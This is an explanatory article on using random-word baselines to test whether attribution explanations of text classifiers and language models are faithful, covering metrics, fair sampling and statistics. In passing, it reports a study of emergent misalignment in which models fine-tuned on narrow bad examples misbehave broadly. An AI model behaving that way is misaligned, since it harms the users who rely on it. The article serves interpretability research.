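# Random-selection baselines for testing whether explanations are faithful

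## What does a faithfulness test measure, and why compare it with random words?

A random-selection baseline is a control for testing explanations of machine-learning models. An explanation method selects the parts of an input that are supposed to have mattered for a model's output. For a text classifier, such as a program that labels film reviews positive or negative, the explanation is often a handful of words from the review. Researchers test it by removing those words, or by keeping only those words, and measuring how much the model's output changes. For the random baseline, they repeat the test with the same number of randomly chosen words. The result shows how much of the change any removal of that size would have caused.

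### How explanation methods select words

Most of the methods at issue are feature attributions, which give an importance score to every word or token (the unit of text a language model processes, often a piece of a word). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sort them into families by their mathematics. Some methods use gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes when the input changes slightly. Integrated Gradients, for instance, adds up gradients along a path from an empty reference input to the real one. Others alter the input and observe the result. LIME, for example, runs the model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple, readable model to the outputs.

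To turn word scores into a selection, researchers usually take the k highest-scored words, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) do in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The resulting set is the rationale. Chat models can also be asked for the words directly. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) prompts the model to "List all and only the most important words for determining the sentiment".

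These methods often pick different words. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. A user with two conflicting explanations of one prediction needs a way to choose between them, and reading them is a poor way to choose.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

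In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depended on, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation gives the model's actual grounds. The same problem arises in consumer credit. As Shanklin and colleagues note, lenders in the United States must give a refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal, and those reasons must reflect the real basis of the decision.

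Human judgement cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Checking whether users perform better with explanations does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words were picked at random.

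Recent results on large language models suggest that the gap between the two properties exists in practice. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families to edit a text minimally so that their own classification of it would change. When prompted to identify the key evidence first, the models more often edited words that human annotators had marked as evidence, but their edits changed their classifications less often.

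### Three measures on one sentence

Faithfulness tests therefore examine the model's behavior rather than people's judgments. Highlighting a set of words implies that they mattered more to the output than the rest. If that is true, erasing them should change the output more than erasing other words does. This reasoning assumes that words contribute more or less independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing.

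*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven English text datasets with human-marked evidence. It turned this logic into the two measures that most later work uses. Let x be the full text, r the rationale, and p the probability that the model gives to the label it predicted for the full text. That label stays fixed, even if removing text makes another label more probable.

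comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is how far the label's probability falls when the rationale is removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only the rationale is kept, and lower is better. Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means the label's probability rose when the supposedly important words were removed, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation.

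A third measure ignores probabilities and looks only at labels:

flip rate = (inputs whose predicted label changes when r is removed) ÷ (all inputs)

If the label changes for 30 of 100 reviews, the flip rate is 30%. Kalyvas and colleagues use the same formula with text the model has edited itself, rather than text with words removed.

Suppose a classifier gives the made-up review *The acting in this short film is superb* a 0.95 probability of being positive. An explanation method with k = 2 selects *acting* and *superb*. The table shows this pair beside two random pairs, and all the probabilities are invented.

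| Selected words | p without them | Comprehensiveness | p with only them | Sufficiency | Label flips on removal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *acting*, *superb* (explanation) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 | yes |
| *this*, *film* (random) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | no |
| *in*, *superb* (random) | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.10 | no |

The last row shows how coarse the flip rate is. Removing *in* and *superb* lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.40, but "positive" is still the more likely of the two labels, so the flip counts as zero.

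Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can also conflict. In *A superb cast in a superb film*, the first *superb* may well be sufficient as a one-word rationale, but its comprehensiveness is poor because removing it changes little while the second *superb* remains. Shanklin and colleagues prove more generally that the two measures can rank a pair of explanations of the same output in opposite order.

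Both scores depend on k, so DeYoung and colleagues also compute them for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and report the average. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which applies the two measures to large language models, uses 10% to 50% in steps of ten percentage points. Scores from the two schemes are not directly comparable, because removing half of a text does more damage than removing a hundredth of it.

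"Removing" a word also requires choosing an operator, the method used to remove it. Deletion closes the gap and would leave *The in this short film is*. Masking puts a neutral symbol or an all-zero vector in the word's place. Replacement puts in other words, which may carry a meaning of their own. Sarpong and Commey treat what a feature's absence means as one of the basic choices behind any attribution, and the replacement values they list include zeros, the average of the data, a sample from the training data and a paraphrase. Any of these operators may produce text unlike the model's training data, which is itself a weakness of the measures.

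### Why a raw score has no natural zero

A comprehensiveness of 0 means that removing the words left the probability unchanged. A score above 0 does not by itself show faithfulness, because deleting any words damages a text, and even an explanation with no connection to the model will usually score above 0. The eight words of the constructed review form 28 possible pairs, seven of which include *superb*. If those seven pairs scored around 0.40 and the other 21 around 0.05, random selection would average about 0.14, and the explanation's 0.50 would be a good score. On another text, or with another model, random pairs might average 0.30, and an explanation that scored 0.30 would be no better than random selection.

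In *ERASER*, the score that random words get varies a lot between datasets. DeYoung and colleagues gave tokens random importance scores, averaged the results over ten runs and reported them beside those of three real methods, explaining that the measures depend on the underlying model. Random comprehensiveness was close to zero on two datasets of very long documents and 0.081 on e-SNLI, a set of short sentence pairs. Attention weights, which a network assigns to tokens as it combines them, scored 0.080 on a set of commonsense questions, slightly above the random score of 0.072 on the same questions and about the same as the random score on e-SNLI.

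Attention's faithfulness scores alone do not show whether it does better than random selection. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, it was hardly distinguishable from chance. Its comprehensiveness was 0.037, against 0.034 for random tokens, and its sufficiency was 0.122, the same as for random tokens. LIME scored 0.212 and 0.014 on the same model and texts, so a method could do better than chance there. On e-SNLI, attention's sufficiency was 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random tokens.

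### When scores rose and explanations did not improve

In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) give the clearest case for reading the random score first. They studied what happens to explanations when a model is given texts from a domain it was not trained on, as deployed models often are. They expected faithfulness to fall along with accuracy.

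Chrysostomou and Aletras trained BERT-base, a language model from 2018, separately on each of six review datasets. SST and IMDB (films) and Yelp (mostly restaurants) have positive and negative labels. The other three contain Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments, and add a neutral label. Without further training, they tested each model on texts from its own dataset and from the two others with the same labels, giving 18 combinations, 12 of them out of domain. For each combination, they scored five attribution methods and a random allocation of importance, averaging over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

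They also rescaled both measures to run from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better. They divided each fall in probability by the fall that occurs when the whole text is zeroed out, and for sufficiency they then subtracted the result from 1. If the zeroed-out review in the constructed example had a probability of 0.35, the full fall would be 0.60, and the explanation would score 0.50 ÷ 0.60 = 0.83 on comprehensiveness. This rescaling fixes the ends of the scale at the intact text and the empty one, but random words can still score above zero. The pair *this*, *film* would score 0.33 on the rescaled sufficiency, and in the study random tokens scored between 0.16 and 0.41 on sufficiency and between 0.12 and 0.27 on comprehensiveness.

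Many scores unexpectedly rose out of domain, as they did for the model trained on Yelp. The table gives that model's F1, a measure of classification accuracy, and the comprehensiveness of DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

| Test texts | Model's F1 | DeepLift | Random words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (own domain) | 96.9 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
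| SST | 86.8 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| IMDB | 88.6 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The DeepLift and random scores rise by the same amount, which suggests that the model's predictions changed more easily when words were removed, while DeepLift's advantage over chance stayed the same. The DeepLift column alone would suggest that the explanations became more faithful as the model became less accurate. The raw score is even more misleading for scaled attention (attention weights multiplied by their gradients). Its sufficiency score rose from 0.32 on Yelp to 0.45 on SST, but the random score rose from 0.23 to 0.41, so its lead over random words fell from 0.09 to 0.04.

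In some cases, some methods did no better than random selection. With a model trained on musical instruments and tested on pantry goods, random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.27. Attention scored 0.22, DeepLift 0.25, InputXGrad (which multiplies each input by its gradient) 0.27, and Integrated Gradients 0.29. Scaled attention scored 0.51, and it stayed above the random baseline on both measures in all 18 combinations. The other four methods scored close to or below random even though the predictions did depend on some words more than others, as scaled attention's score shows.

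The average over rationale lengths understates how poorly attention did. When Chrysostomou and Aletras removed only the top 2% of tokens in the same combination, attention scored 0.04 and random words scored 0.19. So the tokens that attention ranked highest mattered considerably less to the prediction than tokens picked at random.

Of the 60 out-of-domain comprehensiveness scores (five methods, 12 combinations), seven fell below the random score and two equalled it. All nine were on Amazon reviews; every method scored above random on the film and restaurant reviews. DeepLift also fell below random on the digital music and pantry reviews when the model had been trained on reviews of the same kind, so a random baseline is needed in the home domain as well.

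Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend considering an attribution method for out-of-domain explanations only if it scores above the random baseline. This is a sound minimum. They also suggest that the larger the deviation from random, the more faithful the explanation. This is harder to accept as a general rule, because the room above the random score may differ between datasets. They report the random scores without a standard deviation, so it is hard to tell whether the difference between 0.29 and 0.27 is meaningful.

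This early result comes from a small, old model and concerns classification only, so its exact figures should not be applied to current language models. The reasoning still holds, and newer work uses random controls with other units and measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts label changes and uses as many random tokens as the explanations contain. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) selects whole sentences and tests how well a language model's generated text is preserved. Random sentences received a negative score on its combined measure.

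### Two claims that a random baseline can support

The first claim is that the method selects words better than chance does for this model, these texts and this measure. Scaled attention met that standard throughout the 2022 study, but plain attention did not. To support the claim, the comparison must use the same number of words and the same operator for the method and for random selection.

The second concerns the measure, which is of little use if it cannot separate a real explanation from a random one. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) tested six measures this way. It paired explanations from established methods with random importance scores for the same texts and counted how often each measure rated the real explanation as more faithful, a quantity it called diagnosticity. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did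 best, and the two measures based on label flips did worst.

Each claim depends on the other. To conclude that a method beats chance, we have to trust the measure. But to grade the measures, Chan and colleagues had to assume that established methods are very likely to be more faithful than random scores. That assumption is reasonable, but safer in some cases than in others. Integrated Gradients, one of the methods they used, exceeded random comprehensiveness in all 18 combinations that Chrysostomou and Aletras tested, but by only 0.02 in two of them. When a method and random words score the same, we cannot tell from the scores alone whether the method failed to find the important words or the measure failed to register them.

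## How is a fair random selection drawn?

A random selection is a fair control when it differs from the explanation only in which words it contains. Any other difference, such as an extra word or a harsher way of removing words, can by itself produce a gap between their scores. *ICE* (2026), a framework for evaluating explanations of language models, therefore compares each rationale with 50 random token sets and uses the same word-removal method for all of them.

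1. Run the model on the whole text and record the predicted label and its probability.
2. Take the method's rationale and count its words. Call this number k.
3. List all the words that the method could have selected, and draw k of them at random without putting any back.
4. Remove the rationale from one copy of the text and the random words from another, with the same operator. For sufficiency, keep these words and remove everything else.
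5. Score both copies against the label from step 1.

Both averages must then cover the same texts. Step 3 needs several repetitions, because a single draw can be lucky.

### Flip rates that chance produces

If we know which words a label depends on, we can calculate the random flip rate exactly. We rarely know this for real models, but invented cases show how widely the rate can vary. In a text of n = 10 words, there are C(10,k) ways to choose k words, and a random draw is equally likely to produce any of them.

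Suppose that a single word decides the label. A selection flips the label if it includes that word, which happens with probability k/n.

If removing any one of three words from a ten-word input flips the label, the label stays the same only when all k randomly selected words come from the other seven. The flip rate is therefore 1 − C(7,k)/C(10,k).

Finally, suppose that two words support the label and both must be removed, as with the repeated *superb* in the earlier example. The selection must contain those two and any k − 2 of the other eight, which happens with probability C(8,k−2)/C(10,k).

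| What flips the label | Random flip rate | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one decisive word | k/n | 20% | 50% |
| Removing any of three words | 1 − C(7,k)/C(10,k) | 53% | 92% |
| Removing two words together | C(8,k−2)/C(10,k) | 2% | 22% |

A method with a 50% flip rate at k = 2 would be far above chance if two particular words had to be selected together, and slightly below chance if any one of three words were enough. Long rationales can also make a good method look almost random. A perfect selection of two or more words would flip the label every time in all three cases, but where any one of three words is enough, that is 47 percentage points above chance at k = 2 and only 8 at k = 5.

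### How a mismatch creates a false gap

Replacing the explanation method with a dummy that also picks words at random shows the effect of breaking a rule. In a fair comparison, the dummy's average lead over the random baseline is zero, so any nonzero average lead is a false gap.

The method and the baseline need to be tested on the same texts because random scores vary between datasets. Suppose that random words have an average comprehensiveness of 0.10 on one dataset and 0.20 on another. If the dummy is tested on the second dataset and the baseline on the first, the dummy will score 0.10 higher only because the datasets differ.

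A fair baseline removes the same number of words from each input as the method being tested. If the dummy removes three words from the ten-word text with one decisive word and the baseline removes two, their expected flip rates are 30% and 20%. Matching only the average number of words over the dataset does not fix this. Suppose a dataset has one text of 10 words and one of 40, each with one decisive word, and the dummy removes 20% of each, or two words and eight. Its expected flip rate is 20% on both. A baseline that removes the average number, five, from each text would have expected flip rates of 50% and 12.5%, or 31% overall, so the dummy would appear to be 11 points worse than chance.

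Equal text lengths do not make the comparison fair if k still varies. Suppose every text has ten words, and the dummy removes one word from half of the texts and five from the rest, while the baseline removes three from each. If removing any one of three particular words flips the label, the dummy flips 61% of labels and the baseline 71%. If two particular words must both be removed, the dummy flips 11% and the baseline 7%. Matching only the average k can therefore favor either side, and nobody can tell which without knowing how the model uses the words.

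**Sampling without replacement.** A baseline that puts each word back after drawing it can draw the same word twice and remove fewer words than intended. Five draws from ten words yield about 4.1 different words on average. The chance of removing a single decisive word therefore falls from 50% to 41%, which gives the dummy a false lead of 9 percentage points over the baseline.

The random draw should exclude everything that the method cannot select. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025), for example, discards the scores of the special markers at the start and end of each text before looking for the highest-scored token. This matters more with a chat model, because the prompt also contains instructions. Suppose a ten-word review follows 40 words of instructions, the method may highlight only the review, and one word in the review is decisive. A baseline that draws two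 words from the whole prompt will include that word 4% of the time, instead of 20% if it draws only from the review. It may also delete part of the instructions and disrupt the answer for an unrelated reason.

A fair random selection uses the same unit as the explanation. A rationale of five words may contain eight tokens, so removing five random tokens would remove less text and could leave fragments from which the model still recognizes a word. The mismatch between sentences and tokens is larger. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested whether the features selected by MExGen, an attribution method, help to predict a Llama-3 model's answers. MExGen's top sentence raised the exact-match score by 16.9 points, while random sentences raised it by 4.5 points on average over three seeds. Single tokens did poorly whether they were selected by MExGen or at random. Comparing MExGen's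 sentence with random tokens would therefore have credited the method with the 4.5 points that a random sentence adds.

A fair test hides the random selection with the same operator it uses for the explanation's selection, because the operator itself can have a large effect. *OmniTrace* (2026), which traces a multimodal model's answers to parts of its input, measured this effect. Hiding one random text passage behind blank tokens lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.03 nats per token. Replacing every token in the passage with the same average vector lowered it by 1.70 nats per token, which made the answer's tokens, on average, less than a fifth as probable. If a test used average vectors for the explanation and blanks for the baseline, an explanation that chose its passage at random would seem to beat the baseline by about 1.67 nats per token. Using average vectors for both would remove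 this false gap, but the test would still mainly measure the damage from the replacement, so *OmniTrace* does not use them for text. On video and audio, the two replacements gave similar results.

A random baseline's score applies only to the replacement value used to compute it. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), even the ranking of real attribution methods is highly sensitive to this choice. The baseline in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) replaced randomly selected words with words of the same part of speech. The study replaced the top-scored words in two ways, with arbitrary words from the same chapter and with words of the same part of speech. Arbitrary words may do more damage wherever they are placed, so only the second comparison isolates the effect of which words were selected. In that comparison too, replacing the top-scored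 words made the language model much worse at predicting the next word, while replacing random words had little effect.

### Random words, random content words and random phrases

Even under these rules, a uniform draw sets a low standard, because it is as likely to pick *the* as *superb*. Suppose a ten-word text has five function words, such as *the* and *of*, and five content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and so on), one of which decides the label. A method that avoids function words and otherwise guesses will flip the label 40% of the time at k = 2. A uniform draw from all ten words will flip it 20% of the time, so the method beats that baseline even though it does no better than a random draw of content words.

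Such a method correctly treats function words as unimportant to this model, but it does not identify which content word matters. The stricter control, which draws only content words, also depends on the word list used. Many lists of function words include *not*, so the control never selects it. If the model depends on *not*, random content words may be easier to beat than words drawn uniformly from the whole text.

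Attribution methods do have biases of this kind, and some have nothing to do with the task. Kamp and colleagues trained two classifiers, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on artificial sequences of 20 tokens with randomly assigned labels, so there was nothing to learn and the classifiers performed at chance. Unbiased attribution methods would have spread their top-scored tokens evenly over positions and token types. Instead, on sequences of full stops and commas, plain gradients strongly favored the first position in ModernBERT, and Integrated Gradients favored full stops over commas. The researchers compared these patterns with simulated random choices and found that noise could not explain them for any combination of model, method and dataset.

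If the decisive words in a real dataset tend to come early, a method that favors early words will beat words chosen uniformly at random, even if it ignores what the text says. A baseline can control for position by drawing words from the positions the method usually selects. One simple way is to reuse the positions the method selected in another text of the same length.

Rarity can mislead in the same way. *TAME* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples misbehaves more broadly. Masking the 40% of response tokens with the highest attribution scores cut the misbehavior by a factor of 23 in a Llama model and 36 in a Qwen model, while a uniform random mask of the same size did not reduce it. The high-scoring tokens also seemed to share a style, with many overconfident words such as *completely* and *perfectly*. But attribution scores correlated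 at 0.68 with how unexpected a token was to the original model, and in Qwen, controlling for rarity largely removed the apparent concentration of these words. Comparison with a uniform mask could therefore show that the selected tokens mattered, but not that their style was the reason.

Some methods select phrases instead of separate words. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) distinguishes top-k rationales, the k highest-scored tokens wherever they appear, from contiguous rationales, the span of k tokens with the highest total score. Whether the tokens are contiguous can matter as much as their scores. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained classifiers whose only input was the rationales. When they selected rationales with Integrated Gradients, trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, the F1 was 69.1 with top-k rationales and 87.0 with contiguous ones, but most of the other methods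 did worse with contiguous rationales.

Randomly scattered words are the wrong control for an explanation that selects a phrase. Suppose a model's prediction changes only when two neighboring words are both removed. In a ten-word text, a random pair of words matches them 2% of the time, but a random two-word span matches them 11% of the time, because there are only nine such spans. A method that picked two-word phrases at random would therefore succeed five times as often as the scattered-word control.

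In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) controlled for layout in a study with human readers. Their model selected 10% to 50% of the words in each of 100 film reviews, and the random baseline selected the same number of words from each review under the same continuity constraint. Readers saw only the selected words and guessed the review's sentiment. At 10%, they were right 61% of the time with the model's selection and 63% with the random one. At 40%, the model's selection was clearly better. The study measured usefulness to readers rather than faithfulness, but the same matching can be used directly in removal tests.

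When a measure averages over several rationale lengths, the natural control is a random ranking of tokens, like the one DeYoung and colleagues obtained from random token scores. The random top 5% is then part of the random top 10%, as it is for a real method. Separate draws at each length would lose this nesting.

| Random selection | What it has in common with the rationale | What a lead over it shows |
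|---|---|---|
| Uniform words | Number of words | The method does better than blind choice |
| Content words | Number and type of words | It tells important content words from unimportant ones |
| Words from the same positions | Number and place | It does more than favor certain places |
| Contiguous span | Number and layout | It finds the right phrase, and not just any phrase |
| Random ranking | Number at every cut-off | Its ordering as a whole is informative |

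Comparing a method with words drawn uniformly at random is enough to show that it beats chance. Showing that it finds the particular words behind a prediction also requires, at a minimum, a comparison with random content words. A method that returns phrases needs to be compared with random spans.

### Matching single tokens with pairs of phrases

Matching the number of tokens is harder when explanations differ in form. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans. Each input had two parts, such as a claim and the evidence for it, and each pair linked one part with the other. A token pair contains two tokens, and a span pair usually contains more. Removing the top three explanations of each form would therefore remove far more text for span pairs and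 raise their comprehensiveness for that reason alone.

Sun and colleagues matched the number of selected tokens separately for each text. They counted the distinct tokens in the top three span pairs, then went down the rankings of single tokens and token pairs until these covered the same number. In every case, they replaced the selected tokens with a mask symbol. They also used three random baselines, which selected tokens, token pairs and span pairs at random.

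Their results show why each form of explanation needs its own baseline. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, they measured how well the explanations of a BERT model matched the pairs that people had marked as relevant. Span pairs derived from Shapley values, which average a token's effect over many combinations of other tokens, scored 30.2, while random span pairs scored 33.8. Random token pairs scored only 23.4, so using them as the baseline would have made the Shapley span pairs seem better than chance.

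In a study reprinted in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun and colleagues matched the token counts of the real explanations to one another for each text, but matched the random selections only to the average count over the dataset. Single-token explanations still beat random tokens on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency across two models and two datasets, which uneven counts alone are unlikely to explain. The close results are less certain. On FEVER, the fact-checking dataset, token pairs and span pairs had difficulty beating random selections on sufficiency. Sun and colleagues suggest that long inputs make it harder for explanations to capture the model's processing, but matching on average could also have shifted these scores in either direction. Drawing the exact number of tokens for each text would have removed this doubt with little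 extra work.

### Soft measures and the number of words kept

All the rules so far assume that a test either removes a word or keeps it. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) proposed softer versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that use the scores themselves. A model represents each token as a vector of numbers. Soft sufficiency keeps each number in the vector with a probability equal to the token's score, and soft comprehensiveness keeps it with a probability of one minus the score. These versions are meant to account for differences between important words and to avoid inputs with whole words missing.

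A later version for large language models keeps or erases each token's whole vector. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this version can keep different numbers of words for different sets of scores. Each word with score s survives with probability s, so the expected number of surviving words is the sum of the scores. Suppose a method scores two words in a ten-word text at 0.9 and the other eight at 0.05. It keeps 2.2 words on average. Random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 keep five on average, and the model will usually stay closer to its original output with five words than with two.

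The same thing happened on IMDB reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Higher soft sufficiency is better in this version, unlike in the original measure.

| Scores from | Expected words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| InputXGrad | 19 | 0.086 |
| DeepLift | 20 | 0.087 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 21 | 0.087 |
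| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat six of the seven real methods. The exception was Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, which also kept far more words than the rest.

Their correction sets a target share π of words to keep and raises every score to a power α, choosing α for each text and method so that the transformed scores average π:

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₘ^α) ÷ m = π

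Here m is the number of words. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a power below 1 raises them and a power above 1 lowers them, without changing their order. To keep half of the ten-word text, the method in the example needs an α of about 0.32. Each of its two important words is then kept with probability 0.97 and each of the other eight with probability 0.38. This keeps five words on average, the same as with the random scores. For soft comprehensiveness, π sets the expected share to remove. Huang and Chan repeated the test for every π from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, averaged 15 random maskings at each step and took the area under the resulting curve.

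After the correction, random scores fell to last place on soft sufficiency, averaged over five datasets, for both the Llama model and a Mistral model. On soft comprehensiveness they stayed in the middle, sixth of nine for one model and tied for sixth with Integrated Gradients for the other. On SST, a dataset of short film-review sentences, they came first for one model and second for the other. So unequal word counts explain much of the random baseline's success on soft sufficiency, but several methods still fail to beat it on soft comprehensiveness when the expected counts are equal.

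The correction equalizes only the expected number of words kept. In any single masking, one method may keep four words and another six, and averaging over many maskings does not fully remove the effect of this difference if the output changes nonlinearly with the number of words kept. A stricter control would shuffle each method's scores among the words of the same text. This preserves the average and spread of the scores and changes only which word gets which score.

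Grad-ELLM's first place on soft comprehensiveness for both models should also be given less weight. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan tried up to five settings for the number of network layers the method combines, and kept the one that did best on these same measures. A fair random baseline would get the same number of attempts and keep its best one.

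## How many random draws are needed, and what does their standard deviation show?

For an average score over a few hundred texts, five to ten random draws per text are usually enough. More draws make the estimate of the random baseline more precise, but they do little to show whether a method's lead over it would hold on other texts. Papers often report the baseline as a mean ± standard deviation over a few seeds, where each seed gives every text one random selection. That standard deviation measures how much the baseline varies with the random selections, which is only part of the comparison's uncertainty, though readers can easily mistake it for the whole.

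### Four sources of variation

The gap between an explanation method and random words would change if the researchers drew different random words. It would also change if they used other texts, retrained the model, or reran a method that uses random numbers, such as LIME, which alters texts at random.

| Source of variation | How to measure it | Included in the standard deviation over five random draws? |
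|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Draw new words for the same texts | Yes |
| Sample of texts | Compare scores across texts | No |
| Trained model | Retrain the model with other seeds | No |
| Explanation method | Rerun the method on the same texts and model | No |

A standard deviation over "seeds" does not necessarily describe random baselines, because training runs and explanation methods have seeds too. In *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026) used seeds to measure the randomness of their own method, which uses a partly random search to explain models that classify graphs, such as molecules. They reran it on the same model and the same 20 graphs. With explanations of at most ten edges, one version scored 0.462 ± 0.017 on a set of molecules and 0.916 ± 0.061 on a set of artificial graphs. A standard deviation over random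 baselines would not include this variation from the search.

Some standard deviations mix several sources of variation. *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026) notes that some of its summaries pool 21 combinations of dataset and seed. Their standard deviations therefore include differences between datasets and do not measure the spread between seeds alone.

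The choice of texts often adds more uncertainty to a score than the choice of seeds. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) compared the two in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, using a grammar test covering 24 languages. For 16 of the languages, retraining the model with another seed changed the score less than the uncertainty from the limited number of test items.

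### Five seeds over 500 texts

Suppose five random seeds over the same 500 texts give comprehensiveness scores of 0.262, 0.271, 0.268, 0.274 and 0.265, with a mean of 0.268. An explanation method scores 0.281, which is 0.013 above the random mean.

The **standard deviation** measures how far single values typically lie from their mean. It is calculated by squaring each value's distance from the mean, adding up the squares, dividing by the number of values minus one, and taking the square root. Here it is 0.0047, and the lead is 2.7 times as large. Dividing by the number of values instead would give 0.0042. The choice of divisor matters more with fewer seeds. With three, it changes the result by a factor of 1.22, as *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) points out.

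The **standard error** measures how uncertain the mean is. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of values, so here it is 0.0047 ÷ √5 = 0.0021. More seeds reduce the standard error, but the standard deviation settles near a fixed value.

A **95% confidence interval** is a range calculated so that, if the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges would include the true value. With many values, it extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the mean. With five, the multiplier is 2.78, because five values give only a rough estimate of the spread. The interval for the average random score on these 500 texts runs from 0.262 to 0.274. The method's score of 0.281 is above this interval, so the method beats the average random selection on these texts.

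This is enough for some purposes. A lender checking the explanations of 500 particular credit refusals, for example, doesn't need to generalize to others. But papers usually claim that a method works on texts of a certain kind, and for that claim the 500 texts are themselves a sample.

The standard error of the per-text differences measures this uncertainty. Each difference is the method's score on a text minus the average random score on the same text. If the 500 differences have a standard deviation of 0.25, their standard error is 0.25 ÷ √500 = 0.0112, and the 95% interval for the lead runs from −0.009 to 0.035. The true lead could therefore be almost three times as large as the observed one, or slightly negative. The results across seeds show only that the baseline is stable, so they don't establish that the lead would hold on new texts.

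The seed standard deviation of 0.0047 is small mainly because each seed's score is an average of 500 draws, one per text. It implies that the scores of different random selections from a single text typically have a standard deviation of about 0.11 (0.0047 × √500). With 50,000 texts, the seed standard deviation would fall to about 0.0005, regardless of how good the method is.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, prove the corresponding result for repeated training runs that share one test set. The spread between runs correctly measures the uncertainty about the difference between methods on that test set. But if the test items happen to favor one method, adding runs does not reduce that advantage, and the spread between runs does not reflect it. Variation between test items can be used to estimate how large such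 an advantage might be, but only for new items of the same kind. Generalizing to other kinds of text requires several datasets.

### More draws or more texts

A short formula shows how draws and texts trade off. Let N be the number of texts and R the number of random draws per text. Let a be the standard deviation, across texts, of the method's lead over the average of all possible random selections. Let b be the typical standard deviation between random selections from the same text. Then

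standard error of the lead = √((a² + b² ÷ R) ÷ N)

Extra draws reduce only the term with b, while extra texts reduce every term. In the constructed case, a is about 0.245 and b is about 0.106.

| Texts | Draws per text | Random selections to score | 95% interval extends by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | ±0.0234 |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | ±0.0219 |
| 500 | 50 | 25,000 | ±0.0216 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | ±0.0117 |
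| 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | ±0.0110 |

Increasing the number of draws per text from five to 50 requires ten times as many random selections but narrows the interval by less than 2%. Using 2,000 texts with one draw each requires fewer selections than using 500 texts with five draws each, and the interval is about half as wide. However, the additional texts also need explanations, which can take a lot of computation if the explanation method runs the model hundreds of times per text.

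As a rule of thumb, ten random draws per text are enough if the scores of random selections from one text vary no more than the method's lead varies between texts (b no larger than a). The confidence interval for the average lead is then at most 5% wider than it would be with unlimited draws. Ranking a single explanation among random ones requires many more draws.

Researchers can estimate the required numbers before the experiment. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a small pilot to find the standard deviation s of the paired differences, and a decision about the smallest improvement Δ worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs is about

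(2.80 × s ÷ Δ)²

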